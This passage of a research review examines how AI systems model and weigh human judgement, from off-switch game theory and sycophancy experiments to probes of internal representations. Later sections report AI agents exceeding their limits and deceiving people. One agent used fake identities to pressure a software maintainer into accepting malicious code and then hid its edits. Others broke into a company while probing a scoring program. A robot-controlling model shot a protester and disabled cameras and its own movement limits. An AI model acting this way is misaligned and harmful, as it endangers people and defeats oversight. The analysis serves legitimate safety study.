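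Russell also rejects the paperclip story as a description of his proposal, because a machine could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people might really want. If they started it with a broad range of possibilities, evidence would gradually lead it towards the right one. Even if the designers left out people's exact goals but included a version close enough to give people 99.9% of what they could have had, Russell thinks people would probably still be much better off than through their own efforts. Yudkowsky replies that any rule anyone now knows how to state would lead the machine far from human values. He adds that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that does the right thing but doesn't let people correct it.

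According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human goals that can't be corrected. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it could, because no amount of observed behaviour can correct a false assumption about how people err. Russell can cite Hong and colleagues, who showed that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of the human cause only limited errors in the inferred goals. Neither result establishes how large the errors would be in a realistic system.

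Some defenders of assistance games accept that a machine that had learned everything would stop deferring, and they see no harm in it. They argue that good parents do not grant every wish a toddler expresses in a tantrum. They concede that the margin for error may be narrow, since the comparison assumes that the machine has become a good parent.

### The signalling game

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lets the robot learn a person's tastes before it decides whether to ask her. In a signalling game, one player knows something that the other doesn't and sends a message about it. Here the message is a list of the person's choices, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The robot uses this list to estimate how much she would enjoy any other amount of butter, and how uncertain that estimate is. It can then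 cook a new recipe, keep to her usual one or let her decide.

The person is boundedly rational. A random error affects how she judges each recipe, so she often confuses two that are almost equally good but rarely two that differ greatly in quality. Benavoli and colleagues prove results for four cases.

| | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain of her tastes | Asking is never worse than the alternatives | Asking is never the best option |
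| Robot is uncertain of her tastes | Asking is always the best option | Asking is best if the robot's uncertainty outweighs her errors |

If the robot is certain, it expects to learn nothing from her answer, so asking her can only introduce a mistake. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for a robot to consult someone who errs, but it isn't sufficient. Benavoli and colleagues reach similar conclusions when the person makes no random errors but cannot tell close options apart.

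Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens when communication carries a penalty. A robot that is certain then never asks, even if the person is infallible. In the hedge example, an infallible owner's answer is worth 1.2 when the robot is 80% sure, 0.3 when it is 95% sure and 0.06 when it is 99% sure. At 99%, any penalty above 0.06 for interrupting her would outweigh the benefit. The researchers advise people who value the off switch not to penalise messages to the robot.

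In 1,000 simulations, robots received 30 noisy preferences each and used one of four methods to estimate the person's tastes. One method kept only the most probable estimate, and robots using it never let the person decide. The other three methods tracked uncertainty, and robots using them sometimes deferred to the person, in broadly similar proportions. Benavoli and colleagues liken the first method to a neural network that outputs one number with no measure of its confidence, and warn against building robots that way.

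The simulated robots had no switch to disable. Benavoli and colleagues count every decision not to ask as disabling the switch, but a robot that cooks a risotto without asking would not necessarily resist someone who tried to switch it off. The proofs also assume that both players know the range of tastes the robot starts from and how likely each one is, which they acknowledge is unlikely in real applications.

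### From the game to trained systems

The proof that a robot should always be willing to ask assumes that the robot wants only what is good for the person, interprets evidence correctly, makes a single decision and can consult her with no downside. It also assumes that she knows better than the robot what the action is worth to her. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines the assumptions that the game happens once, that the person is rational and that her feedback has no downside. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce robots that do not accept correction. Some of these robots still come close to accepting it, which may be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and the post suggests treating openness to correction as a matter of degree.

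The robots in these studies follow decision rules that researchers wrote. No trained system is known to weigh its uncertainty about a person's goals against that person's error rate when deciding whether to accept correction. Astral Codex Ten reports the objection that nobody knows how to build such uncertainty into a system through deep learning, the method behind current language models. Training rewards behaviour, which many different internal processes could produce. Russell replies that this is a limitation of deep learning, not of AI in general, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods designers can program directly, such as AlphaZero's search.

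Part of RLHF looks like the single-estimate method, since a reward model usually gives each answer one score. But after training, the language model doesn't use those scores to decide whether to ask the user. If an assistant defers when a user objects, that may simply be because raters preferred deference during training.

The game predicts that such an assistant should defer less often as its own confidence rises and as the user's record of errors gets worse, which experimenters could test. An assistant could also fit that pattern out of habit, without representing anyone's goals. To tell the difference, experimenters could hold the assistant's confidence and the user's record fixed and change only how much a wrong decision would harm the user. With gains of 4 and losses of 6, a robot that is 95% sure should not ask an owner who errs 20% of the time. If the loss from a wrong cut were 60,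 the robot should ask, because asking would be worth 2.44 and acting at once only 0.8.

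## How language models weigh a person's word

Users often tell a chat assistant that its answer is wrong, and the assistant then faces a small version of the off-switch decision. Bayes' rule gives the right response if the question has two possible answers and the user's errors are independent of the model's.

### A benchmark for taking advice

Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer, which is odds of 7 to 3, and a person disagrees. If the person is right with probability q, the model should multiply its odds by (1 − q)/q. For someone who is right 80% of the time, that factor is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so the odds fall to 7 to 12, or 37% confidence. If the person agrees instead, the model should divide its odds by the same factor.

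| How often the person is right | Model's confidence after the person disagrees | Model's confidence after the person agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 37% | 90% |
| 60% | 61% | 78% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |

Only the person who is right 50% of the time gives answers that are noise. The person who is right 60% of the time provides some evidence, but too little to change the model's answer, so an experimenter who recorded only the model's answers would miss it.

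One way to measure the weight a model gives to advice is to divide the change in its confidence by the change that Bayes' rule requires. A weight of 1 is correct, and a weight near 0 for a reliable person would mean the model was treating that person's judgement as noise. Comparing the model's reactions to agreement and disagreement is not enough to measure this, because the correct changes differ in size. In the table, disagreement from the person who is right 80% of the time should lower the model's confidence by 33 percentage points, while agreement should raise it by only 20.

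### Advice from a second model

An experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, comes close to this test. The researchers asked language models to choose between two possible latitudes for each of various cities, and worked out each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then told the model that a second language model with a stated accuracy, such as 70%, had picked one of the options, and asked for its answer again. The second model did not exist, so the researchers could combine any opinion with any accuracy from 50% to 100%. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others they replaced that answer with "xx".

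The table shows the weights when the first answer was hidden, and how often each model changed its answer after opposing advice.

| Model | Weight of opposing advice | Weight of supporting advice | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 2.58 | 1.10 | 85% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 3.40 | 1.26 | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2.44 | 1.08 | 88% | 84% |
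| o1-preview (OpenAI) | not measurable | not measurable | 82% | 36% |

The models gave supporting advice roughly the right weight, but they gave opposing advice two to three times too much. These ratios are a rough guide, because they can become very large when Bayes' rule requires only a small change.

A model should switch to an adviser's answer only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time until its confidence reached 92% for an adviser who was right 60% of the time, and 96% for one who was right 70% of the time. In effect, it treated the 60% adviser as though they were right 92% of the time. Gemma should have ignored an adviser who was right 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin flip, but it still switched more than half the time when its confidence was below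 77%.

GPT-4o changed 35% of its answers even when its first answer was hidden and it received no advice, so advice does not explain all of the switching.

Showing the models their own first answers had the opposite effect and made them less likely to switch. It raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that a different model had given the first answer, showing it no longer made Gemma less likely to switch, so Gemma gave the answer extra weight only when it was presented as its own.

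In an ordinary conversation the model's earlier answer is visible, so both biases operate at once. In Gemma 3 12B they nearly cancelled out, and its confidence after opposing advice was about 9 percentage points higher than Bayes' rule requires. GPT-4o's confidence was 25 points too low.

A small DeepSeek model seemed to ignore the adviser, although it answered the latitude questions about as well as the other models. Kumaran and colleagues describe its failure to follow advice as a lack of ability.

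The prompt described the adviser as trained on the same data, which makes shared errors likely, but the Bayesian benchmark assumes independent errors. The adviser was also a machine, so the results show how much weight models give to an outside opinion, but not whether they give less weight to a person's.

### Sycophancy and training on approval

Giving too much weight to opposing opinions resembles *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when users are wrong. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may be partly responsible, and cite earlier research in which it increased sycophantic behaviour.

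RLHF can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. If a rater cannot check answers and approves whatever matches her own opinion, a model that always agrees with her earns her approval every time, whether she is right 80% of the time or 50%, while a model that always answers correctly earns it only when she is right. Training on her ratings therefore rewards agreement just as much when her opinion is noise as when it is good evidence, and does not train the model to distinguish the two. Real raters check some answers, which weakens the effect.

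An assistant that has learned to agree with users to get high ratings may give in without changing its estimate. Counting how often a model gives in therefore does not measure how much weight it places on the user's opinion as evidence.

Sycophancy explains only part of what Kumaran and colleagues found. They expected a sycophantic model to give too much weight to agreement as well as contradiction, but the models gave supporting advice nearly the right weight. The models also switched answers more often when the adviser was more accurate and less often when the models themselves were more confident, as a sensible reasoner would, although not at the right rates. Sycophancy also doesn't obviously explain why the models were more likely to keep an earlier answer when they could see it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that two separate mechanisms are involved, an oversensitivity to contradiction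 and a tendency to stick to visible earlier answers.

Training on checked answers should have a different effect from training on ratings. A model that is 70% sure of its answer, and is rewarded only for a correct final answer, does best to defer to a person who is right 80% of the time and to keep its own answer when the person is right 60% of the time. In principle, this would teach it to tell reliable people from unreliable ones. But it can learn this only from problems that include people's opinions, not from a mathematics problem presented alone. Rewarding only the final answer also gives the model no credit for lowering its confidence from 70% to 61%, as it should when the less reliable person disagrees.

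The results for GPT-4o and o1-preview suggest such a difference but don't establish it. OpenAI built o1-preview to reason at length before answering, and developers usually train such models partly on checked answers. When the models could see their first answers, o1-preview changed its answer after opposing advice 36% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. But o1-preview changed its answer almost as often as GPT-4o when the first answer was hidden, so the lower rate seems to have come mainly from seeing that answer. The two models also differ in many other ways. Kumaran and colleagues propose testing models trained without RLHF but did not do so.

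### Human experts and algorithms

An experimenter can test whether it matters that an adviser is human by changing the adviser's label while keeping the track record the same. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, did this with eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They ran the main experiments in mid-2024 and repeated them with six newer models in January 2026.

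Bo and colleagues first asked the models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, ranging from piloting a plane to recommending music. All eight of the 2024 models rated the human experts higher on average, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 70B). The gap widened when the researchers described the algorithm as an "LLM agent", so the models gave even lower trust ratings to systems like themselves.

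In a second experiment, the models saw ten past predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm and the actual outcomes. They then had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. One predictor was right about 90% of the time and the other about 50%, and the human was the more accurate one in half of the trials. An unbiased bettor would therefore choose the algorithm half the time. The 2024 models chose it 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or criminal reoffending. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

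The table gives the probability that a model bet on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the researchers' regressions. "Larger" and "smaller" refer to the two models tested from each family.

| Models | Human had the better record | Algorithm had the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

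The result in the first row is the closest any of these experiments came to a model treating reliable human judgement as noise. A predictor that has been right nine times out of ten is about 97% likely to be better than one that has been right five times out of ten, if nothing else is known about either. Yet the smaller models usually bet against the human when the human had the better record. The label seems to have caused this, because the models showed no consistent preference when Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms.

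A general belief that algorithms outperform experts could explain some of the bias, and research on clinical judgement gives that belief some support. But the belief would have to be very strong to outweigh such a difference in track records, and the same models had just reported more trust in the experts. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments asked different questions in different formats, so the contradiction may partly be an effect of the format. Even so, a model's statement that it trusts doctors is poor evidence of how it will treat a doctor's opinion.

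By January 2026 most of the bias in the bets had disappeared. The newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly always identified the better predictor. They still did slightly better when the better predictor was the algorithm, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The models' stated trust shifted the other way. Their average ratings of experts and algorithms were now about equal, but all six rated the algorithm higher on more than half of the comparisons. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favourable opinions of AI in the training text may have contributed, but did not test either explanation.

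The smaller models of 2024 may have been bad at counting correct predictions and relied on the label instead. If so, greater ability reduced the bias against people, contrary to the expectation that more capable systems will give human judgement less weight. But the bets do not fully test that expectation, because the models were choosing between two other predictors. A model might compare a doctor with an algorithm fairly and still give the doctor's judgement too little weight compared with its own answer.

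### A taste for machine-written text

A person's opinion often reaches a model as text, so a model biased against the way people write could discount that opinion even with no information about who wrote it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are more likely to choose an item when a language model wrote its description. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, they had one description by a person and one by each of five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The same five models then chose between the human description and a machine-written one.

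The models chose the item with the machine-written description about 78% of the time for products, 63% for films and 61% for papers. These averages come from *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), which re-analyzes the data and examines several rival explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the machine-written descriptions were better. Laurito and colleagues checked this by asking people to make some of the same choices. People chose the products with GPT-4's descriptions only 36% of the time, while the five models chose them between 77% and 95% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 29% for people and between 55% and 76% for the models. The models' preference therefore does not reflect a quality that human readers also saw. The results show that the models and people had different tastes, but they do not show that the models chose worse products,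 because people's choices do not measure quality either.

Some models usually picked whichever description came first, and others whichever came second. In the 27 sets of choices that can be checked from the records, order alone decided a median of 40% of the items. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first description would have chosen the machine-written one exactly half the time. The order effect therefore pulls the results towards 50% and may hide part of the preference for machine-written descriptions, but it cannot have created that preference.

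Another possibility is that each model recognises and favours its own writing. Żatuchin tested whether the models chose their own descriptions more often than expected, given how popular each writer's text was with all five models and how much each model liked machine-written text in general. They did so by 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero (−0.8 to 4.6). The test had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, so any preference for their own text was much smaller than their shared preference for machine-written text. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he asks readers to bear this in mind. The underlying counts are public.

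Models may share this preference because the text is familiar to them. Żatuchin cites research in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. Models trained on similar data would tend to find the same text predictable. Laurito and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and all five of their models date from 2024 or earlier.

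Other studies do find that some models favour their own work. Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines models that screen job applicants. According to a university summary of the research, TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, such a model may favour résumés it wrote over those written by people or by competing models. But the evidence is mixed. In a 2026 study that Żatuchin cites, 20 models judged pairs of answers of equal quality, and eight favoured their own answers while nine favoured the other answers. Another study used questions with checkable solutions and found that when strong models preferred their own answers, it was mostly because those answers were correct.

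In another experiment that Żatuchin re-analysed, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from existing documents and one written by a model. The models relied on the machine-written passage about 15 percentage points more when they had written it themselves. But a passage a model writes usually contains the answer the model would have given anyway. The experiment therefore cannot separate a preference for the model's own prose from confidence in its own answer, and some such confidence is reasonable.

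Laurito and colleagues expect models used as buyers or reviewers to favour other AI systems and people who write with AI assistance over people who write without it. If so, a person could avoid the disadvantage by having a model rewrite their text. Rewriting would not help if the models were discounting human judgement itself.

### Agents that favour their own group

People often favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, and language models learn from text that reflects this habit. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*) had 77 models complete sentences such as "We are…". Nearly all the base models and some of the post-trained ones wrote more favourably about their own group and more negatively about others. If an agent came to see people as the other group, it might treat them worse for that reason alone.

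In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 64 agents based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent played a school pupil in one of two arbitrary groups and divided points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 gave both pupils the same number of points, and lower-numbered columns gave more to the first pupil and less to the second. In one version, column 7 gave each pupil 12 points, and column 4 gave the first 15 and the second 9.

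When both pupils belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was always close to column 7. The next table gives the average column when the first pupil was from the agent's own group and the second from the other. The three versions differed in how many points the second pupil lost for each point the first gained.

| Cost to the other group of each point gained | Other group also made up of agents | Other group described as human |
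|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| About 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents favoured their own group in all three versions, even when the other group lost twice as much as their own group gained. When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned norm of treating people fairly, which restrains the agents only while they believe the others are human. To test this, they planted a false claim in the agents' stored notes that no real people were taking part. The favouritism returned, although the task still described the other group as human. In the version where the other group lost one point for each point the agents' own group gained, the average choice fell as low as 2.88, which was more biased than when the agents were dealing with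 one another. A filter that removed unverified claims about identity from the stored notes brought the choices back to about column 7.

The large changes are convincing, but some of the smaller ones are not. Wang and colleagues report a highly significant difference between averages of 6.53 and 6.97, but their standard errors are about 0.2 each, so an ordinary comparison would not find it significant. They also say the bias persists when agents are uncertain whether the others are human, but their experiments planted a specific false belief and did not test agents that were simply unsure.

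It is also unclear whether the agents ever favoured machines over people. They were all playing school pupils, so they may have thought of agents in the other group as children too. One agent explained an extreme choice by saying it wanted to support a classmate. The experiment shows that the word "human" can suppress a bias between arbitrary groups, at least in this one small model. But the groups described as human contained no real people, and the agents divided points without hearing anyone's opinion, so an agent that divided points fairly with people might still ignore their advice.

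## What models represent internally and write about people

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and read the reasoning that many models write before they act. Either might reveal how a model represents a person when its answers do not.

### Reading a fact and changing it

Inside a language model, each layer of the network represents the text as long lists of numbers, the model's internal activity. A typical probe estimates one fact from such a list as follows:

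P(fact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of numbers, w gives each number a weight, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Researchers collect texts for which they know the answer, find the weights that predict it best, then test the probe on texts they held back.

Suppose the program that reads chest X-rays holds only two numbers, 2 and 1, before it gives its 80% estimate of pneumonia. A probe with weights of 1.5 and 0 and a constant of −1 computes 1.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 − 1 = 2, which gives an 88% probability that the doctor will write "no pneumonia". If the probe's forecasts are accurate for many images, the program's activity contains information about what the doctor will write.

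But the part of the program that produces the pneumonia estimate may depend only on the second number. In that case, changing the first number from 2 to −1 would lower the probe's forecast to 8% but leave the estimate at 80%. If the estimate changed instead, that would be evidence that the program uses the information. The chess network Maia-2 similarly represented threats without using that information when it predicted blunders.

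Interventions can also give misleading results. A large enough change to a network's activity may disrupt its output for reasons unrelated to the fact being studied, so researchers compare it with equally large changes in random directions. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the fact. For example, a probe trained to detect elderly users might respond to any mention of pensions.

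### Users and characters

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a chat model's internal representation of its user. They trained probes on simulated conversations with a version of Meta's Llama 2, and the probes could read the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activity. They then shifted that activity in the directions the probes had identified. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, the model stopped offering direct flights to a user who asked how to travel from Boston to Hawaii.

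So the model inferred what kind of person it was dealing with and used the inference. It might also give less weight to the opinions of a user it took to be uneducated, but the experiment didn't test this, because it measured only which advice people received.

A belief is harder to represent than a user's age, because the model has to keep it separate from the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied this in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, using stories in which, typically, a character forms a belief, the situation changes, and the character either notices or doesn't. For example, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and may not see a colleague replace it with almond milk. Using probes on two small language models, the researchers could tell whether a belief was true from the standpoint of someone who knew the whole story, and whether it was true from the character's.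 When they altered the activity that carried this information, how well the models answered questions about the characters changed greatly.

These are early results from small models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the process in more detail in a much larger Llama model. In the stories used, two characters each fill a container, and the text states whether one can see what the other does. The model attaches something like a serial number to each character, object and content. When a question asks what a character believes is in a container, the model uses these numbers to look up the right content. If the text says that one character watched the other, a further step adds what the watcher saw. The researchers tested this account by copying the model's internal activity from one story into another and checking that the answers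 changed as predicted.

A system that can separately represent how things are and what a person thinks can also represent that person's judgement as an error. None of the three studies tested whether a person's belief changes the model's own estimate. There was no reason for it to do so in the stories, because the text already specified what was in the cup.

### Making self and other more alike

Keeping another person's beliefs separate from its own helps a model to explain a misunderstanding, and also to cause one. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to reduce deception by training models to represent themselves and others more similarly. They used pairs of prompts that differ in whether they concern the model or somebody else, and adjusted the model to reduce

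L = average of (h_self − h_other)²

where h_self and h_other are the model's activity on the two prompts.

In the main test, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms to go to, one with an expensive object and one with a cheap object. An answer counts as deceptive if it sends him to the room with the cheap object. Training reduced deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2% in a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% in Google's Gemma 2 27B, and from 100% to 2.7% in a model with 78 billion parameters. The models' general abilities declined little or not at all.

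The test is narrow, and it is debatable whether a well-behaved assistant should direct a burglar to the valuables. The models may also have learned something shallower than honesty. A model that no longer distinguishes well between where it would go and where the burglar should go may simply name the room with the expensive object.

Taken to its limit, the method would also stop a system from distinguishing people's beliefs from its own. An assistant has to detect that a user believes something false before it can correct them. If the X-ray program represented the doctor's judgement as its own, it could not detect her disagreement or learn from it. Greater overlap might make a system less likely to exploit people's mistakes, but it does not by itself make the system treat their judgement as evidence.

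### Absolute Zero and the "uh-oh moment"

Probes detect only what researchers build them to detect, but a model's written reasoning can contain remarks about people that nobody was looking for. One such remark appears in *Absolute Zero*, for which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on programming puzzles that the models set for themselves. They did this partly because they worried, as Silver and Sutton do, that a system more intelligent than humans might learn little from tasks written by people.

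The same model plays two roles. As the proposer, it typically writes a short program and an input, and the programming language Python runs the program to find the correct output. As the solver, it receives two of these three pieces and has to supply the third. The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is right. The proposer's depends on s, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

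r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it gets right in seven. A puzzle the solver always or never solves brings no reward, so the proposer's reward is highest for puzzles that the model itself can only just solve.

At step 132 of its training, a version of the model based on Llama 3.1 8B wrote, while planning a puzzle, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They say that the Llama version "occasionally" produced worrying reasoning, and they print one example.

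The model was instructed to write a puzzle that required deep reasoning, described in the prompts as an I.Q. test for a "test subject". Its response began with a plan to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function that would puzzle both machines and "your peers", so the line about humans reads like an overexcited restatement of the assignment. The phrase "less intelligent humans" is also ambiguous. It could mean that humans are less intelligent than machines, or it could refer only to the less intelligent among them. The model was also weak, solving 13.2% of the problems in a standard mathematics test after training, up from 10.6% before.

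Self-play seems unlikely to have taught the model a low opinion of people, because no person attempted its puzzles and its rewards came from Python and from its own success as solver. The rewards did favour difficulty, which fits the other half of the remark. When Zhao and colleagues compared programs that did the same job, the proposer's were on average slightly more complex than the solver's. The words about humans had no such connection to the rewards and more likely came from the base model, which had learned from a great deal of human writing, including boasts and science fiction.

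A later analysis makes this somewhat more plausible. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts, while a trained version solves the first in 50% and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained version averages 25% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained version will still solve only the first.

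Chae and colleagues found a similar pattern in two models trained by the Absolute Zero method. The trained models did better than the base models when given few attempts and worse when given many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that self-play mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already have given. They also found that outputs became less varied during training, but that variety fell less in the proposer's role, in which the Llama model wrote its remark. An odd sentence is therefore less surprising there than in a solution. However, they tested only Qwen models and studied solutions to problems, not remarks about people.

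Nobody has published a count of how often the Llama model wrote such things before and after self-play, so the passage cannot show that the training changed the model's attitude to people. It is also unknown whether the remark affected the puzzle program that the model wrote next.

### Fake identities and a real maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs.

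In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

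The agent's behaviour fits a model of the maintainer in which his approval is predictable and can be influenced. Inventing supporters makes sense only if he is more likely to approve something when others seem to want it, and hiding earlier activity makes sense only if what he knows will affect his decision. An agent that regarded his decisions as random would have had no reason to do any of this, so the behaviour fits modelled error much better than noise.

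The maintainer's position resembles that of the porter, who mattered to the delivery robot's planning only because he might open the door. The agent evidently registered the objection to the code, because it changed its tactics. As far as the report shows, the objection did not lead it to reconsider whether it should be adding the code at all.

The agent may not have had a detailed model of the people it tried to deceive. Human writing contains many accounts of fraud, and the agent could have followed a familiar pattern without representing this maintainer's beliefs. Whatever model it had was also not good enough to fool the maintainer. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a protected environment.

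How often agents behave this way is uncertain. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single agent's sustained line of activity.

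The circumstances partly encouraged the behaviour. Some prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and no prompt forbade deception. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to succeed as intended. AISI cannot say whether or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the case still shows that it could model a person's reactions, but is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it believed was real.

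Outside experts disagree about how to interpret it. In Stokel-Walker's article *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to describing such agents as having gone rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she considers people who deliberately equip agents to do harm the more immediate danger. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, is more struck by how often agents chose unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. He points out that the same thing has happened with several developers' models, although the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Both views are compatible with an agent that had no particular opinion of the maintainer and manipulated him because he was an obstacle to its task.

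A second incident that summer provides even less evidence of how agents view people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. If that is right, they were focused on the score and paid little attention to the company's staff.

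### A protester in front of the door

A model needs some idea of what a maintainer will believe to deceive him, but it can force someone out of a doorway knowing only that he is in the way. In November 2026, Kezin, hronir and Chua gave five models control of a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools (*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*). The models received an image from the robot's camera at every step, and their only task was to deliver a package.

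In one scene, a protester blocked the entrance to the warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot him in 21 of 30 runs and then continued with the delivery. In another, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone.

A Romanian news report, *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026), adds that the protester was an environmental activist who posed no danger. It reports that GPT-5.6 also shot the man with the bat in 13 of 30 runs. In the same scene, Fable 5.2 tried to restrain him, Astra 6.2 called for help and continued its delivery, and Opus 5.5 abandoned the delivery and tried to reach the emergency services. In a third scene, where someone was spraying graffiti, no model used violence, but in three runs GPT-5.6 entered a staff room, disabled the security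 cameras and removed limits on its own movement.

The protester was expressing a judgement that the delivery should not go ahead. A robot that took this as evidence might have stopped to ask whether its instructions still applied. GPT-5.6 usually treated him as an obstacle, but that does not show how it modelled people. A system could have shot him whether it considered his protest meaningless or understood his motives perfectly. Shooting the attacker is even more ambiguous, because a model might do it out of concern for the worker.

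GPT-5.6 shot the man blocking its task more often than the man hurting somebody. This comparison is suggestive at best, because if the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about 7% of such experiments. The difference between models is clearer. All five had the same task and tools, and three did not use the gun in any of their 90 runs, so a model that can control the robot does not have to treat a person in its way as GPT-5.6 did.

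Telling GPT-5.6 that it was in a simulation also seemed to change its behavior. In a smaller test of the scene with the attacker, it shot him in 7 of 10 runs when it had only the delivery instruction, and in 1 of 10 when the researchers told it that it was in a simulation. By contrast, the agents that divided points between groups became less fair once they believed that no real people were taking part. GPT-5.6 may have taken the mention of a simulation as a sign that somebody was testing it. With so few runs, the test supports little more than the conclusion that a few words in the prompt can change how a model treats people.

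Some harm in such simulations may come from misunderstanding. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A model that does this because it has misread the scene has not formed any view of toddlers. The models' good written answers were a poor guide to what they did with the robot. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these figures do not predict how often such things would happen in a home.

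### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Much of what observers say about agents' motives is based on text the agents wrote. That text may leave out what influenced an agent's answer, or may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Two further examples printed by Zhao and colleagues show how loosely a model's written reasoning can be connected to its answer. In one, the Llama version had to predict what a short program would output for the word "cookie". Its reasoning included a variable value that appears nowhere in the program and a false statement that a condition was satisfied, but its answer, "False", was correct.

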